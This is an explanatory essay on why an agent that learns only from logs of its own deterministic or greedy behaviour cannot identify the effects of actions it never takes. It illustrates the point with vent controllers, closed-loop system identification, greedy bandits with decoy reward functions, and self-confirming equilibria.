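# Why an agent that learns only from its own narrow behaviour cannot identify the effects of its actions

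## What it takes to know the effect of an action

Causal inference is the part of statistics that distinguishes what an action causes from what merely tends to accompany it. Doctors use it to judge drugs and economists use it to judge subsidies, but it applies just as much to artificial agents. A program that steers a boat, ventilates a building or edits code acts repeatedly and usually keeps a record. Its owners would like to learn from that record what the program changed in the world, including side effects. But the record holds only the outcomes of actions the agent took, and an effect is the difference between such an outcome and what would have happened under an action it did not take.

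Suppose a controller in an office building reads the carbon dioxide level every hour. It always opens a vent if the level is high and keeps it shut otherwise. The record contains 1,000 hours with high carbon dioxide, all with the vent open, and in 300 of them the room next door turned cold. The vent's effect on the number of cold hours depends on how many of those 1,000 hours would have been cold with the vent shut. If the answer is 300, the vent made no difference overall. If it is 50, the vent added a net 250 cold hours. If it is 400, the vent prevented a net 100 cold hours, which could happen if the open vent draws warm air past the neighbours' door.

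### Policies, logs and potential outcomes

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The situation can include the past. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), for example, define a policy in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* as a sequence of decision rules for choosing each action based on everything the agent has perceived and done so far. A policy may be deterministic, like the vent controller's, or partly random. An action's propensity is the probability that the policy takes it in a given situation. The log is the record of situations, actions and outcomes that builds up while a policy runs.

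Each hour in the log has two potential outcomes. Y(open) is the state of the neighbouring room if the vent is open in that hour, and Y(shut) is its state if the vent is shut, with 1 for cold and 0 for not cold. The effect of opening the vent in that hour is Y(open) − Y(shut). The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the idea with a patient called Zeus, who receives a new heart and dies five days later. If we knew that Zeus would have lived without the transplant, we would say the transplant killed him. We can't know this, because we never see both outcomes for the same patient. *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics* (Lee and Lemieux, 2010) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

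The usual solution is to consider the average effect of opening the vent. Over the hours with high carbon dioxide, this is the share that would be cold with the vent open minus the share that would be cold with it shut. From the log, the first share is 0.3.

### Prediction, intervention and hindsight

Three questions about the vent are easy to mix up. The first is what will happen in the next hour of high carbon dioxide. An agent can predict this well from the log. The vent will open, and the neighbouring room has about a 30 percent chance of turning cold. This forecast requires no knowledge of what the vent does, so an agent can predict its own future very well and still know nothing about the effects of its actions.

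Another question is what would happen if somebody held the vent shut in such hours. The action would then come from outside the policy, and the answer averages over the possible weather and door positions in those hours. In causal inference notation, this is the probability of the outcome given do(shut), where "do" marks an action that someone imposes rather than merely observes.

The third question is about a single event. Suppose the room turned cold last Tuesday at three o'clock. Would it have turned cold with the vent shut, given that afternoon's wind and propped-open door? Answering this single-event counterfactual takes more than knowing an average. Bareinboim and colleagues classify the three questions as seeing, doing and imagining. In their example of a braking car, whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about doing, and whether the hard brake prevented the accident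 is a question about imagining. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even perfect knowledge of the averages under every imposed action does not determine what would have happened in a single event, which matters when people want to assign responsibility. Estimating side effects requires at least an answer to the question about doing, where the action is imposed.

### Three conditions and a formula

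A randomised experiment directly shows what happens when an action is imposed. An ordinary record of behaviour can be used instead under the three conditions that Hernán and Robins set out.

Consistency means that when the agent took action a, the outcome in the log is the potential outcome Y(a). This condition can fail when the action is vague. The textbook's example is a weight gain of 20 kilograms, which may affect the heart differently depending on whether it came from eating more or exercising less. "Vent shut" could likewise mean a closed flap with the fan still running, or a closed flap and no fan. Hernán and Robins also assume that one case's outcome does not depend on the action in another case. That assumption easily fails when the cases are hours in the same building, since opening the vent at two o'clock may still chill the room at three. The analyst then has to count the recent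 past as part of the situation.

No confounding means that, among cases in the same recorded situation, the action taken is independent of the potential outcomes. This condition fails if, for example, doctors prefer to give heart transplants to nonsmokers and the records do not mention smoking, because the transplanted patients would have lived longer even without the transplant. No analysis of the same records can verify that there is no confounding, because that would require knowing how patients who never had a transplant would have fared with one.

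Overlap, also called positivity, means that every action being compared has a propensity above zero in every situation of interest. It fails if doctors transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition.

When all three hold, a short derivation turns the unseen average into something an analyst can compute. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write it in three lines. With X for the situation, A for the action and E for the average:

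$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a)] &= \sum_x E[Y(a)\mid X=x]\,P(X=x)\\
&= \sum_x E[Y(a)\mid A=a,\,X=x]\,P(X=x)\\
&= \sum_x E[Y\mid A=a,\,X=x]\,P(X=x)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the average by situation. The second restricts each group to the cases where the agent took action a. This leaves the group's average unchanged if there is no confounding, and it makes sense only if such cases can occur. The third uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the recorded one. Everything in the last line comes from the log. Doing this for two actions and subtracting gives the average effect. An effect is identified when the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it.

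Hernán and Robins have a made-up data set of 20 heart patients on which the formula is easy to watch at work.

| | Transplant | No transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Not critical | 1 of 4 died | 1 of 4 died |
| Critical | 6 of 9 died | 2 of 3 died |

Of the 13 patients who got a transplant, 7 died (54 percent), against 3 of the other 7 (43 percent). That makes transplants look harmful, but sicker patients were more likely to get one. The formula weights the death rate in each row by that row's share of all patients, which gives 1/4 × 8/20 + 2/3 × 12/20 = 0.5 both with and without a transplant. If a patient's condition is the only thing that needs adjusting for, the transplants had no effect on the overall death rate.

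If we delete the three critical patients who had no transplant, as if the doctors had operated on everyone in that state, the formula requires the death rate among zero patients, which is 0 divided by 0. An alternative method, which weights each patient by one over the probability, given their condition, of the treatment they received, still gives death rates of 8/17 with a transplant and 2/17 without. Transplants then seem to quadruple mortality, even though the data were built to show no effect. The 8/17 includes deaths among critical patients, but the 2/17 cannot, because every critical patient left in the data had a transplant. Hernán and Robins warn that such a contrast is between two different groups and has no causal meaning.

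The vent log has the same problem. The formula requires the share of cold rooms among hours with high carbon dioxide and a shut vent, and the log contains no such hours. It contains plenty of other hours with a shut vent, but they are a poor substitute because carbon dioxide was low in all of them. Many would be nights and weekends, when the building is empty and the heating may be down, so a cold room then is little evidence about a crowded afternoon.

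### What is unusual about an agent's own log

People who work with hospital records worry a great deal about confounding, because nobody can list everything a doctor noticed about a patient. For an artificial agent, such a list is often possible, because the policy is a program with known inputs.

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60 percent of the time and green the rest. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind agent presses buttons and keeps a log. Since the colour cannot influence which button it presses, the log gives the correct success rates of 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B. If the agent instead logs the presses of somebody who can see the colour and always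 chooses the correct button, both buttons appear to work every time, because the log is confounded by the colour. Gasse and colleagues require only that an agent collecting its own data have a non-zero chance of taking every action. An agent that only ever presses B will learn that B works 40 percent of the time but nothing about A.

*Counterfactual World Models* uses the example of a boat to show when a hidden disturbance biases a world model, which is a learned predictor of what happens next given the situation and an action. An autopilot steers from camera images, and the log keeps the same images. A hidden current pushes the boat around, but the autopilot gets no information about it beyond what the images show, so the current only adds noise. If a skipper who feels the current steers against it instead, the hard turns to port tend to happen when the water is pushing the boat to starboard.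 The two pushes partly cancel, so a model trained on this log would underestimate the effect of a hard turn. *Counterfactual World Models* proves the general rule that there is no confounding if the policy computes its action from the recorded history, plus random numbers unrelated to the potential outcomes, even when nobody can observe the disturbance. *WhatIf* (2026), which is about robot arms, likewise concludes that hidden physical quantities make prediction harder but confound only when unrecorded information gets into the policy.

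The autopilot's log is free of confounding, but if the autopilot never turns hard, its log can't show what a hard turn would do. The skipper's log may contain many hard turns and still give the wrong answer because of confounding. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) separates these two problems formally, with a small construction for each. In the construction for confounding, a demonstrator sees a coin flip that the log omits and always presses the matching button, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. In one possible world the outcome copies the button, and in another it copies the coin. Both worlds produce identical logs, yet forcing button 1 gives outcome 1 every time in the first world and half the time in the second. Overlap is perfect, since each button gets half the presses, but that doesn't help tell the two worlds apart.

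The vent controller is at the autopilot's end of the scale, and economists have long worked with the same arrangement in scholarships that go to everyone above a cutoff on a test. Lee and Lemieux note that the no-confounding condition is then "trivially satisfied". Among students with the same score, either all get the award or none do, so the award cannot be correlated with anything else. For the same reason, overlap fails at every score. Economists compensate by assuming that outcomes vary smoothly around the cutoff, but that is an assumption about the world, and it does not follow from the rule itself.

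The log's freedom from confounding is also easily lost. Suppose a caretaker starts shutting the vent by hand on freezing mornings without recording it. The log then gains overlap, because it includes some hours with high carbon dioxide and a shut vent. But the neighbouring room would probably have been cold on those mornings anyway, so the log is now confounded.

For agents that run on recorded inputs, missing overlap seems to be the more common obstacle. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) meets its no-confounding condition by logging every variable the policy used, but must separately assume that every action keeps some minimum probability. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) calls overlap, or positivity, "the binding constraint in practice" for coding agents. When such an agent is effectively deterministic at some step,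 it never takes the alternative actions needed for comparison.

*Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (2026) uses data from a real house in Trondheim that is similar to the invented building. The data cover 131 days and 9,468 readings, during which the heat pump ran under its own controller, with no deliberate variation for the study. Forecasting models predicted the indoor temperature a day ahead, first with the heating setpoint as recorded and then with it 6 degrees higher or lower. When the models had only a short history, the forecasts hardly changed. The house may really respond that little within a day, but the study didn't make these shifts in the house itself, so it has no measured response to compare the forecasts with.

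### Missing by rule and missing by chance

An action can be absent from a log because the policy rules it out, or because it is rare and the log is short. Zivich and colleagues give a sample in which all 15 people with a certain combination of traits took the action. Perhaps such people can never do otherwise, or perhaps one in a hundred does, in which case all 15 would take the action 86 percent of the time. The counts are the same either way, so we can distinguish the two cases only with background knowledge. They treat the first case as a failure of identification and the second as a problem of estimation, which a larger sample or a statistical model may fix.

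Hernán and Robins give examples of two kinds of gap in data. Their data on quitting smoking include four white women aged 66, none of whom quit. Some women aged 65 and 69 did quit, so it is reasonable to fill the gap with a model that uses data from neighbouring ages. In a study of a workplace chemical, however, people who are off work are never exposed, so enrolling more people would not fill the gap. Official rules create gaps of this second kind too. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, notes that guidelines exclude patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke from clot-dissolving treatment. A registry of patients treated by the guidelines therefore could not be used to find out what the drug does for late arrivals.

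The border between the two kinds of gap is not always sharp. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to an allergic patient by mistake, yet Zivich and colleagues count this case as a gap by rule, although the probability is above zero. A vent controller that skipped one opening in 10,000 at random would technically have overlap, but there would still be a 90 percent chance that 1,000 hours of its log contained no skipped opening. With a program, we can read the propensities from the code instead of guessing them from the log. The actual vent controller has no random element, so its propensity for keeping the vent shut at high carbon dioxide is exactly zero.

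## Why more data from the same policy does not reveal the missing effects

If the vent controller runs for another ten years, its log will grow by tens of thousands of hours, but none of them will combine high carbon dioxide with a shut vent. A short proof shows that no method of analysis can work out from this log what a shut vent would do when carbon dioxide is high, even by using the low-carbon-dioxide hours or the order of events.

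### Two buildings with the same log

Suppose two buildings run the same controller. They behave identically when carbon dioxide is low, and when it is high and the vent is open, the neighbouring room turns cold 30 percent of the time in both. They differ only when carbon dioxide is high and the vent is shut. In the draughty building, the room never turns cold under those conditions, so the open vent causes every cold hour at high carbon dioxide. In the warm-air building, the room always turns cold with the vent shut, and opening it prevents this 70 percent of the time by drawing warm air past the door.

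Now take any particular log of n hours and ask how probable it is in each building. Write x for the situation in an hour, a for the action, y for the outcome and π(a | x) for the propensity. The probability of the log is a product with three factors for every hour:

$$
P(\text{log})=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t\mid \text{earlier hours})\;\pi(a_t\mid x_t)\;P(y_t\mid x_t,a_t)
$$

Each situation has the same probability in both buildings. The propensity is also the same, because both buildings run the same program. The probability of the outcome differs only in hours when carbon dioxide is high and the vent is shut.

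If a log contains an hour in which the agent chose "shut" when the state was "high", the product that gives the log's probability includes π(shut | high), which is zero, so neither building can produce the log. If the log contains no such hour, the product doesn't include the only number on which the buildings differ, so it is the same for both. Every possible log, whatever its length n, is therefore exactly as probable in the draughty building as in the warm-air building.

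The two buildings produce the same logs with the same probabilities, so any method that computes its answer from the log, whether a simple average or a large neural network, gives the same answers with the same probabilities in both. But the correct answers differ, because opening the vent raises the share of cold hours by 30 percentage points in the draughty building and lowers it by 70 points in the warm-air building. Whatever number a method returns, its distances from +30 and −70 add up to at least 100 points, so its average error is at least 50 points in at least one of the buildings. Always answering −20, the midpoint, gives an error of exactly 50 points in both.

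Prior beliefs don't solve the problem. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data, and here that ratio is 1. Someone who considers the two buildings equally likely before seeing the log should still consider them equally likely after seeing a million hours of it.

The two buildings are the extreme cases. If q is the share of these hours that would be cold with the vent shut, the effect of opening it is 0.3 − q. Because q can be anything from 0 to 1, the effect can be anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions determine a range but not a single value. Assuming that an open vent never warms the neighbours would rule out the negative values, but that assumption would have to come from knowledge of the building.

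More hours do improve the estimate of the 30 percent. If the hours are independent, its margin of error is about 3 points after 1,000 hours and about 0.1 points after a million. The range for the effect stays 100 points wide throughout, and it includes zero, so the owner can't even say whether the vent makes the room colder or warmer. (There is a small exception. If the room had turned cold in every single hour with the vent open, the effect could not be negative.)

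The proof also holds if the learner revises its policy as it goes, as long as no version of the policy shuts the vent at high carbon dioxide. The logs would still be the same in both buildings.

### Experts that the router never picks

The same argument applies inside a neural network. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each input to one or more modules called experts. Here the router is the policy, picking an expert is the action, and the network's internal state is the situation. If the router always picks expert 3 when the task is to double a number, that pattern alone does not show that expert 3 does the doubling. Checking this requires overriding the router.

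Suppose the network reaches a certain group of internal states with positive probability, but the router never picks a particular expert in any of them. Wang and colleagues prove that records of the router's normal operation do not identify what this expert would do in those states. The proof constructs two sets of experts that agree wherever the router uses them and differ where it doesn't. They add that more samples from the same policy do not solve the problem. Solving it requires either a structural assumption that links the missing cases to recorded ones, or interventions that give the missing choice a positive probability.

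Their proposition has two limits. First, it holds only if the models under consideration allow more than one possible effect in the gap, because an assumption strong enough to leave only one would identify the effect. Second, it covers only quantities that depend on what happens in the gap, so it does not apply to forecasts under the present policy, such as the 30 percent for the vent.

The same paper constructs a network in which a shared part computes every answer correctly and each expert adds zero, yet the router always picks the "right" expert. Someone who only watched this network would see perfect answers and perfect expert labels, but forcing it to use a different expert would not change its answers.

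Small trained networks showed a milder version of this. They applied sequences of four arithmetic operations to the numbers 0 to 30. With only 64 training sequences, one group of networks sent every operation to its designated expert. But when the researchers forced an expert, the network carried out that expert's operation only 37 percent of the time. Networks that also had forced choices in their training did so 99 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the forced choices were extra training data, but they were the kind of data the proposition requires.

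In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed 16 of the 124 combinations of number and operation from all training, including the forced choices. The networks with forced-choice training got every remaining combination right but only about 0.2 percent of the missing ones, compared with about 3 percent for random guessing. Control networks trained on all 124 combinations got all of them right. Networks twice as deep and twice as wide, trained longer on more data of the same kind, got at most 0.1 percent of the missing combinations right. The best result in any variation was 13 percent, in a single run with only four combinations missing.

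The proposition implies only that the training data do not determine the missing answers, so it doesn't predict such low scores. A network that had learned the arithmetic rule behind an operation would have given the missing answers correctly, because the rule covers every number. It would have been relying on a structural assumption that happened to be true. These networks produced the missing answers in some other way, which was also consistent with their training data.

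### What a feedback loop hides

Control engineers met this problem half a century ago. They often have to model a process, such as a ship or a paper machine, from data recorded while a controller is running. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) notes that safety or production reasons often forbid removing the controller for an experiment. Engineers call the loop closed when the measured output determines the input, and open when the experimenter chooses the input freely.

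Let y be the amount by which a room's temperature exceeds its target, and u the heating or cooling that a controller applies. A simple model of the room is

$$
y(t+1)=a\,y(t)+b\,u(t)+\text{noise}
$$

Here a is the share of the deviation that would carry over to the next step without any control, and b is the effect of one unit of control. The controller applies u(t) = −k y(t), where k is its gain, so it cools in proportion to how much too warm the room is. Putting this into the model gives

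$$
y(t+1)=(a-bk)\,y(t)+\text{noise}
$$

The numbers a and b now appear only in the combination a − bk. A long enough log determines this combination to any precision but gives no other information about a or b. Suppose the gain k is 1 and the log shows that a − bk is 0.4. Then the three rooms below fit the log equally well. The last column ignores the noise.

| a | b | Carry-over with k = 1 | Carry-over with k = 0.5 | 1 degree too warm, 10 steps after switching the controller off |
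|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.35 degrees |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 28.9 degrees |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0001 degrees |

In the room with b = 0, the controller has no effect on the temperature. Its log still looks the same as the others, because the controller runs the cooling whenever the room is too warm, and the temperature then tends to fall. An owner who wants to save electricity could switch this controller off without harm. But if the owner switched off the controller in the room with a = 1.4, the deviation would grow by 40 percent at every step.

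Gustavsson and colleagues give this example in general form. Adding any number to b and k times that number to a leaves a − bk unchanged, so infinitely many pairs fit equally well. They stress that knowing the gain does not help. But if a separate measurement shows that a is 0.9, then b must be 0.5.

This failure is more striking than the one in the vent example, where we assumed nothing about how the outcome with the vent shut relates to the outcome with it open. Here we assume a straight-line law with only two unknown numbers, and even that strong assumption isn't enough to identify the effects of the agent's actions.

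### Changing the gain or disturbing the input

Suppose the owner runs the controller at a gain of 1 for part of the time and at 0.5 for the rest. The first part of the log gives a − b = 0.4, and the second gives a value for a − 0.5b. If that value is 0.65, subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5b = 0.25, so b is 0.5 and a is 0.9. In the other two rooms in the table, a − 0.5b would have been 0.9 and 0.4. Pelckmans (2010) works through this case in *System Identification, Lecture 8* and finds that the solution is unique if and only if the two gains differ.

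This result depends heavily on the straight-line law. At any given temperature, the second gain adds only one action to the log, and the effects of all other actions are inferred from the law. If the cooling unit has a maximum output, for example, the law would give wrong predictions for actions beyond it, and a log with two modest gains might contain no sign of this.

Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström (1974), in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control*, prove that by shifting between different linear controllers, engineers can always identify as much of a linear system as they could in an open loop. The number of controllers they need depends only on how many inputs and outputs the system has. In the version by Gustavsson and colleagues, it is at least 1 plus the ratio of inputs to outputs. Two well-chosen controllers are enough for a system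 with equally many inputs and outputs, while a system with four inputs and two outputs needs three.

Alternatively, one can keep a single controller and add an independent outside signal to its commands. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the system is then identifiable regardless of the feedback, as long as every input gets its own signal and the signals vary enough. The signal can be small random changes that make the cooling slightly stronger or weaker than the controller would otherwise set it.

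Experimenters ran two tests on the supertanker *Sea Swift* in the Indian Ocean. The first ran in open loop for 78 minutes. In the second, which lasted 59 minutes, a controller steered in proportion to the heading error while the experimenters added a disturbance to the rudder so that they could identify the ship's response. The two tests gave similar models with similar accuracy. The rudder commands varied much more in the test with the controller, but the variance of the ship's heading was only about a quarter as large. So at least for this ship, the experimenters could learn the rudder's effects while keeping the ship under control.

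Some systems cannot be run without a controller. The same paper describes a laboratory setup in which a motor tilts a bar to move a ball along it. Without feedback, the ball soon rolls off the end. The experimenters left the controller on and varied the ball's target position. The resulting model agreed with the known physics except at very low frequencies.

However, *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* argues that outside signals pull the control loop away from the behaviour it is meant to maintain. This is one reason to look for feedback laws that make the system identifiable while doing their normal job.

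### When one fixed controller is enough

However, a single fixed controller with no outside signal is sometimes enough to identify the process. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives the exact conditions for systems with one input and one output. Roughly, the controller has to be complex enough compared with the process.

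The room shows how this works. Let the controller also respond to the previous temperature reading, so that u(t) = −k y(t) − m y(t−1). Putting this into the model gives

$$
y(t+1)=(a-bk)\,y(t)-bm\,y(t-1)+\text{noise}
$$

The owner can now work out two numbers from the log, a − bk and bm. Since they know k and m, they can get b from the second number and then a from the first. With k = 1 and m = 0.2, the coefficient of the earlier reading is −0.1 for the room with b = 0.5, −0.2 for the room with b = 1, and 0 for the room where control does nothing, so the owner could tell the rooms apart with a long enough log.

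Random disturbances make the room reach the same temperature sometimes from above and sometimes from below. Because the controller also uses the earlier reading, it then acts differently at the same current temperature. If the earlier reading has no other influence on what happens next, these differences in action are as useful as random nudges for identifying the action's effects.

The result depends on that "if", which is a structural assumption. If the situation includes both readings, the controller still takes exactly one action in every situation, so there is no overlap. Suppose the earlier temperature also affects the next one directly, with coefficient c, perhaps because the walls store heat. The log then determines only a − bk and c − bm, which gives two equations for the three unknowns a, b and c. A room with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 0 produces the same log as one with a = 0.4,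 b = 0 and c = −0.1, where the controller's actions again have no effect.

A model's order is the number of past steps it includes. Gustavsson and colleagues emphasise that one has to know something about the true order in advance, and that the same data cannot confirm it afterwards. In an argument similar to the proof with the two buildings, they add an arbitrary multiple of the controller's equation to the equation of the process and obtain a different process with exactly the same log.

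*Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) extends the exception to systems with several inputs and outputs. If an engineer chooses a suitable family of models that includes the true process, a sufficiently complex controller makes it possible to identify the process from the noise alone. The complexity required depends on the chosen family, not on the true process. For systems with one input and one output, *Identification and the information matrix* (Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues) gives a precise trade-off in which the more complex the controller is, the less varied an outside signal needs to be.

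This seems to conflict with a result from the 1970s, which required outside signals at all the reference inputs (the settings a controller tries to follow) whenever the controller is fixed. Bazanella and colleagues attribute the difference to the older work's definition, which required the estimate to be right under every family of models that can represent the true process, including families of unlimited order. They consider this needlessly strict because engineers always limit the order in practice. In *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*, Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković therefore call data informative relative to a chosen family if no two different models in that family make the same predictions on those data.

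Setting a limit is reasonable when engineers understand a machine's physics well. It is much less safe for an agent whose surroundings nobody has modelled, because without a limit the data always fit another explanation in which the agent's actions do nothing. If a fixed controller computes its action entirely from past readings, any apparent effect of the action could instead come directly from those readings. If the room alone followed the equation that fits the log of room and controller together, and b were zero, the log would be the same, however complex the controller is and however long it runs.

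## When a learner that never experiments stays wrong

The controllers so far follow a fixed rule. A learning agent changes its behaviour as its log grows, but if it always takes the action that currently looks best, it may still never try the actions missing from its log.

Suppose the building controller can clear stale air by opening the vent or running a fan. It earns a reward of 1 if the air clears within the hour and 0 otherwise. The vent works 50 percent of the time and the fan 80 percent, but the controller doesn't know this. It tries each once and from then on takes the action with the higher average reward. There is a 10 percent chance that the vent works on its first try and the fan fails. The fan's average is then 0, and the vent's average can never fall that low, so the controller never runs the fan again. Its estimate for the fan stays at 0 even as it learns more about the vent.

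Computer scientists call a repeated choice like this a bandit problem. The greedy algorithm always takes the action that looks best. They measure its failure by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. Here the agent learns nothing about the fan from using the vent. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out what happens when an agent does know something about how the rewards of different actions are related.

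### Decoys and self-identifiability

A reward function lists the mean reward of every action. The agent starts with a set of reward functions that it considers possible, including the true one. In each round, the greedy algorithm finds the function that best fits the results so far and takes the action to which that function gives the highest mean reward.

A decoy is a false reward function in this set that gives the correct mean reward for its own best action, even though that action is not really the best. An agent that acts on a decoy therefore gets the rewards it expects. A problem is self-identifiable if, for every inferior action, knowing that action's mean reward is enough to work out that it is inferior. This is true exactly when the true function has no decoy.

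Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm succeeds in the first of these cases and fails in the second, if the set of functions is finite:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{No decoy:}\quad & E[R(t)] \le T_0 + (K/\Gamma)^2\cdot O(\log t)\\
\text{Decoy:}\quad & E[R(t)] \ge (t-T_0)\cdot p\cdot \Delta
\end{aligned}
$$

R(t) is the regret after t rounds, T₀ is the number of rounds that supply the starting data, and K is the number of actions. Γ is the smallest non-zero difference, across all actions, between the true function and any other function in the set. Without a decoy, regret grows no faster than the logarithm of time, whatever the starting data. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one result per action, it has a positive probability p of taking the decoy's best action in every later round. In that case it loses Δ per round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to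 time.

Suppose the reward is now an air quality score with random noise of standard deviation 1. The true mean rewards are 0.5 for action A and 0.8 for action B. The controller considers only one other reward function possible, with means of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. This second function is a decoy because it makes A the best action and gives the correct mean for A.

The two functions make the same prediction for the vent, so only the fan's scores can distinguish them. The true function fits better when the fan's average score is above 0.55, and the decoy fits better when it is below. The first fan score has a 40 percent chance of falling below 0.55. If it does, the controller switches to the vent and never switches back, because it gets no more scores for the fan. Even after a good first score, a few poor ones can pull the fan's average below 0.55. Altogether, the controller gets stuck on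 the vent about 69 percent of the time.

Suppose the controller knows that the two means sum to 1.3. This rules out the decoy, whose means sum to 0.8. It also rules out any other trap, because a controller that keeps opening the vent learns that the vent's mean is 0.5, works out that the fan's must be 0.8, and switches to the fan. As with the straight-line law for the heated room, an assumption about the world lets a learner use data on one action to learn about another.

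In the general case, the proof of the trap relies on two events. First, the starting results for all the other actions lie close to the decoy's values. Second, the running average for the decoy's best action stays close to that action's true mean forever. The events are independent and each has positive probability, so both occur together with positive probability. When they do, the decoy always fits best.

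For the other half, suppose the agent has taken an inferior action many times. The action's average result is then close to its true mean. Any function that gives the action a different value fits the data worse than the true function, so the best-fitting function must be right about this action. If the problem is self-identifiable, such a function ranks some other action higher, so the agent stops taking the inferior one.

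Slivkins and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that observe more than their reward. A decoy must then match the real world in everything the agent observes while following the decoy's policy. The draughty and warm-air buildings similarly produced the same log, but a decoy also gives the agent a reason to keep avoiding the action that would distinguish the two worlds.

The theorem guarantees only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, so that probability could be very small. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, give a stronger result for two actions whose rewards are unrelated. They model customers who read all earlier reviews and choose the product that looks best to them. The probability that nearly everyone ends up with the worse product is roughly proportional to the difference in quality between the two. Earlier arguments had shown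 only a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of initial reviews. Pessimistic customers do no better, but even a small share of sufficiently optimistic ones, who give a little-known product the benefit of the doubt, greatly reduces the losses.

### When greedy learning works

Slivkins and colleagues apply their theorem to several common reward structures, after rounding the possible values so that the sets are finite.

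| What the agent knows about rewards | Situations | Greedy learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, means with a known sum | Always the same | Succeeds |
| Linear in the action's features | Always the same | Fails in almost all cases |
| Polynomial in a numerical action | Always the same | Fails in almost all cases |
| Similar actions have similar rewards | Always the same | Fails in almost all cases |
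| Linear in features that vary with the situation | Varied enough | Succeeds |
| Linear in features that vary with the situation | Too little variety | Can fail |
| Similar actions in similar situations have similar rewards | Varied | Fails in almost all cases |

Even when the mean reward is linear, there are usually decoys, which are wrong weights that correctly predict the reward for the agent's current action and make that action look best. Suppose each action sets two switches to +1 or −1, and the mean reward is 0.5 times the first switch plus 0.25 times the second. Setting both to +1 is best and earns 0.75 on average. An agent that always sets the first to +1 and the second to −1 earns 0.25 on average. It would earn the same if the weights were 0.125 and −0.125, and its setting would then be the best one. If the agent believes these weights, more data from the same setting can't correct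 the mistake.

Varied situations can remove such decoys. If each action's features change between situations but the weights stay the same, an agent that does what looks best still tries many combinations of features. Once these combinations vary in every direction, only one set of weights fits the results. Slivkins and colleagues show that small variations around a single situation are enough, although the guarantees on regret weaken as the variations shrink. The greedy algorithm can still fail if one action has a feature that no other action shares. An agent that wrongly believes this feature is harmful avoids the action, and it can't correct the belief by trying other actions.

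*RIE-Greedy* (2026) calls this effect passive exploration and notes that the encouraging results depend on linear rewards, a huge variety of situations, and a world that doesn't change over time. It adds that checking whether the situations vary enough is hard in practice.

Randomness in the policy can also provide exploration. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), a penalty keeps the agent close to a reference policy that chooses partly at random. If the penalty is strong, the agent needs no separate plan for exploration. As the penalty weakens and the agent concentrates on fewer actions, this randomness provides less exploration.

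### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Game theorists described the same problem much earlier. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which every player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. The players can still be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, because they never see it.

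Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate this with a government that chooses between high and low inflation. Low inflation is worth 1 to it and low unemployment is worth 2. Unemployment will in fact be low either way, so the government would get 3 from low inflation and 2 from high inflation. (The paper gives 1 for high inflation, but the payoffs it lists add up to 2.) But the government believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment and leave it with only 1. It therefore chooses high inflation, sees the low unemployment it expected, and has no reason to change its mind.

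A government that wrongly believes a new policy will help tends to discover its mistake, because it tries the policy and sees it fail. A false belief that a good policy would do harm can last much longer, because nobody tries the policy.

A little accidental variation in actions may not correct the learner's mistake. In another of their examples, two countries normally grant monopolies to foreign investors. A unit of investment is worth 3 in total under a monopoly and 4 under competition. Occasionally one country refuses to grant monopolies, and the investor moves everything to the other. An agency that sets policy for both countries sees investment fall to zero after every refusal, and concludes that monopolies are necessary. But if both countries refused, the investor would stay and each country would be better off. The agency's log has overlap if it treats each country as a separate case,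 but doing so ignores that the outcome in one country depends on the action in the other.

Fudenberg and Levine argue that players can escape such an equilibrium only by experimenting enough with actions they don't normally take. Whether experimenting is worthwhile depends on how patient the players are and how bad they expect the results to be. In their simulations, an agent chooses between a familiar action worth 0 and an untested one that earns +1 or −1 each time. The agent values next period's reward at 90 percent of this period's. When the untested action was worth 0.5 on average but the agent expected −0.5, it never tried the action. When the action was worth 0.9 and the agent expected −0.2, it spent 96.5 percent of its time on the better action, with later periods counted for less. An impatient agent that valued next period's reward at 50 percent never tried an action it expected to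 be worse than the familiar one.

Even sufficiently patient players, who experiment enough to learn what happens one step away from their usual behaviour, can keep false beliefs about situations two or more steps away. An agent may learn what happens if it shuts the vent once and still be wrong about what it could do afterwards.

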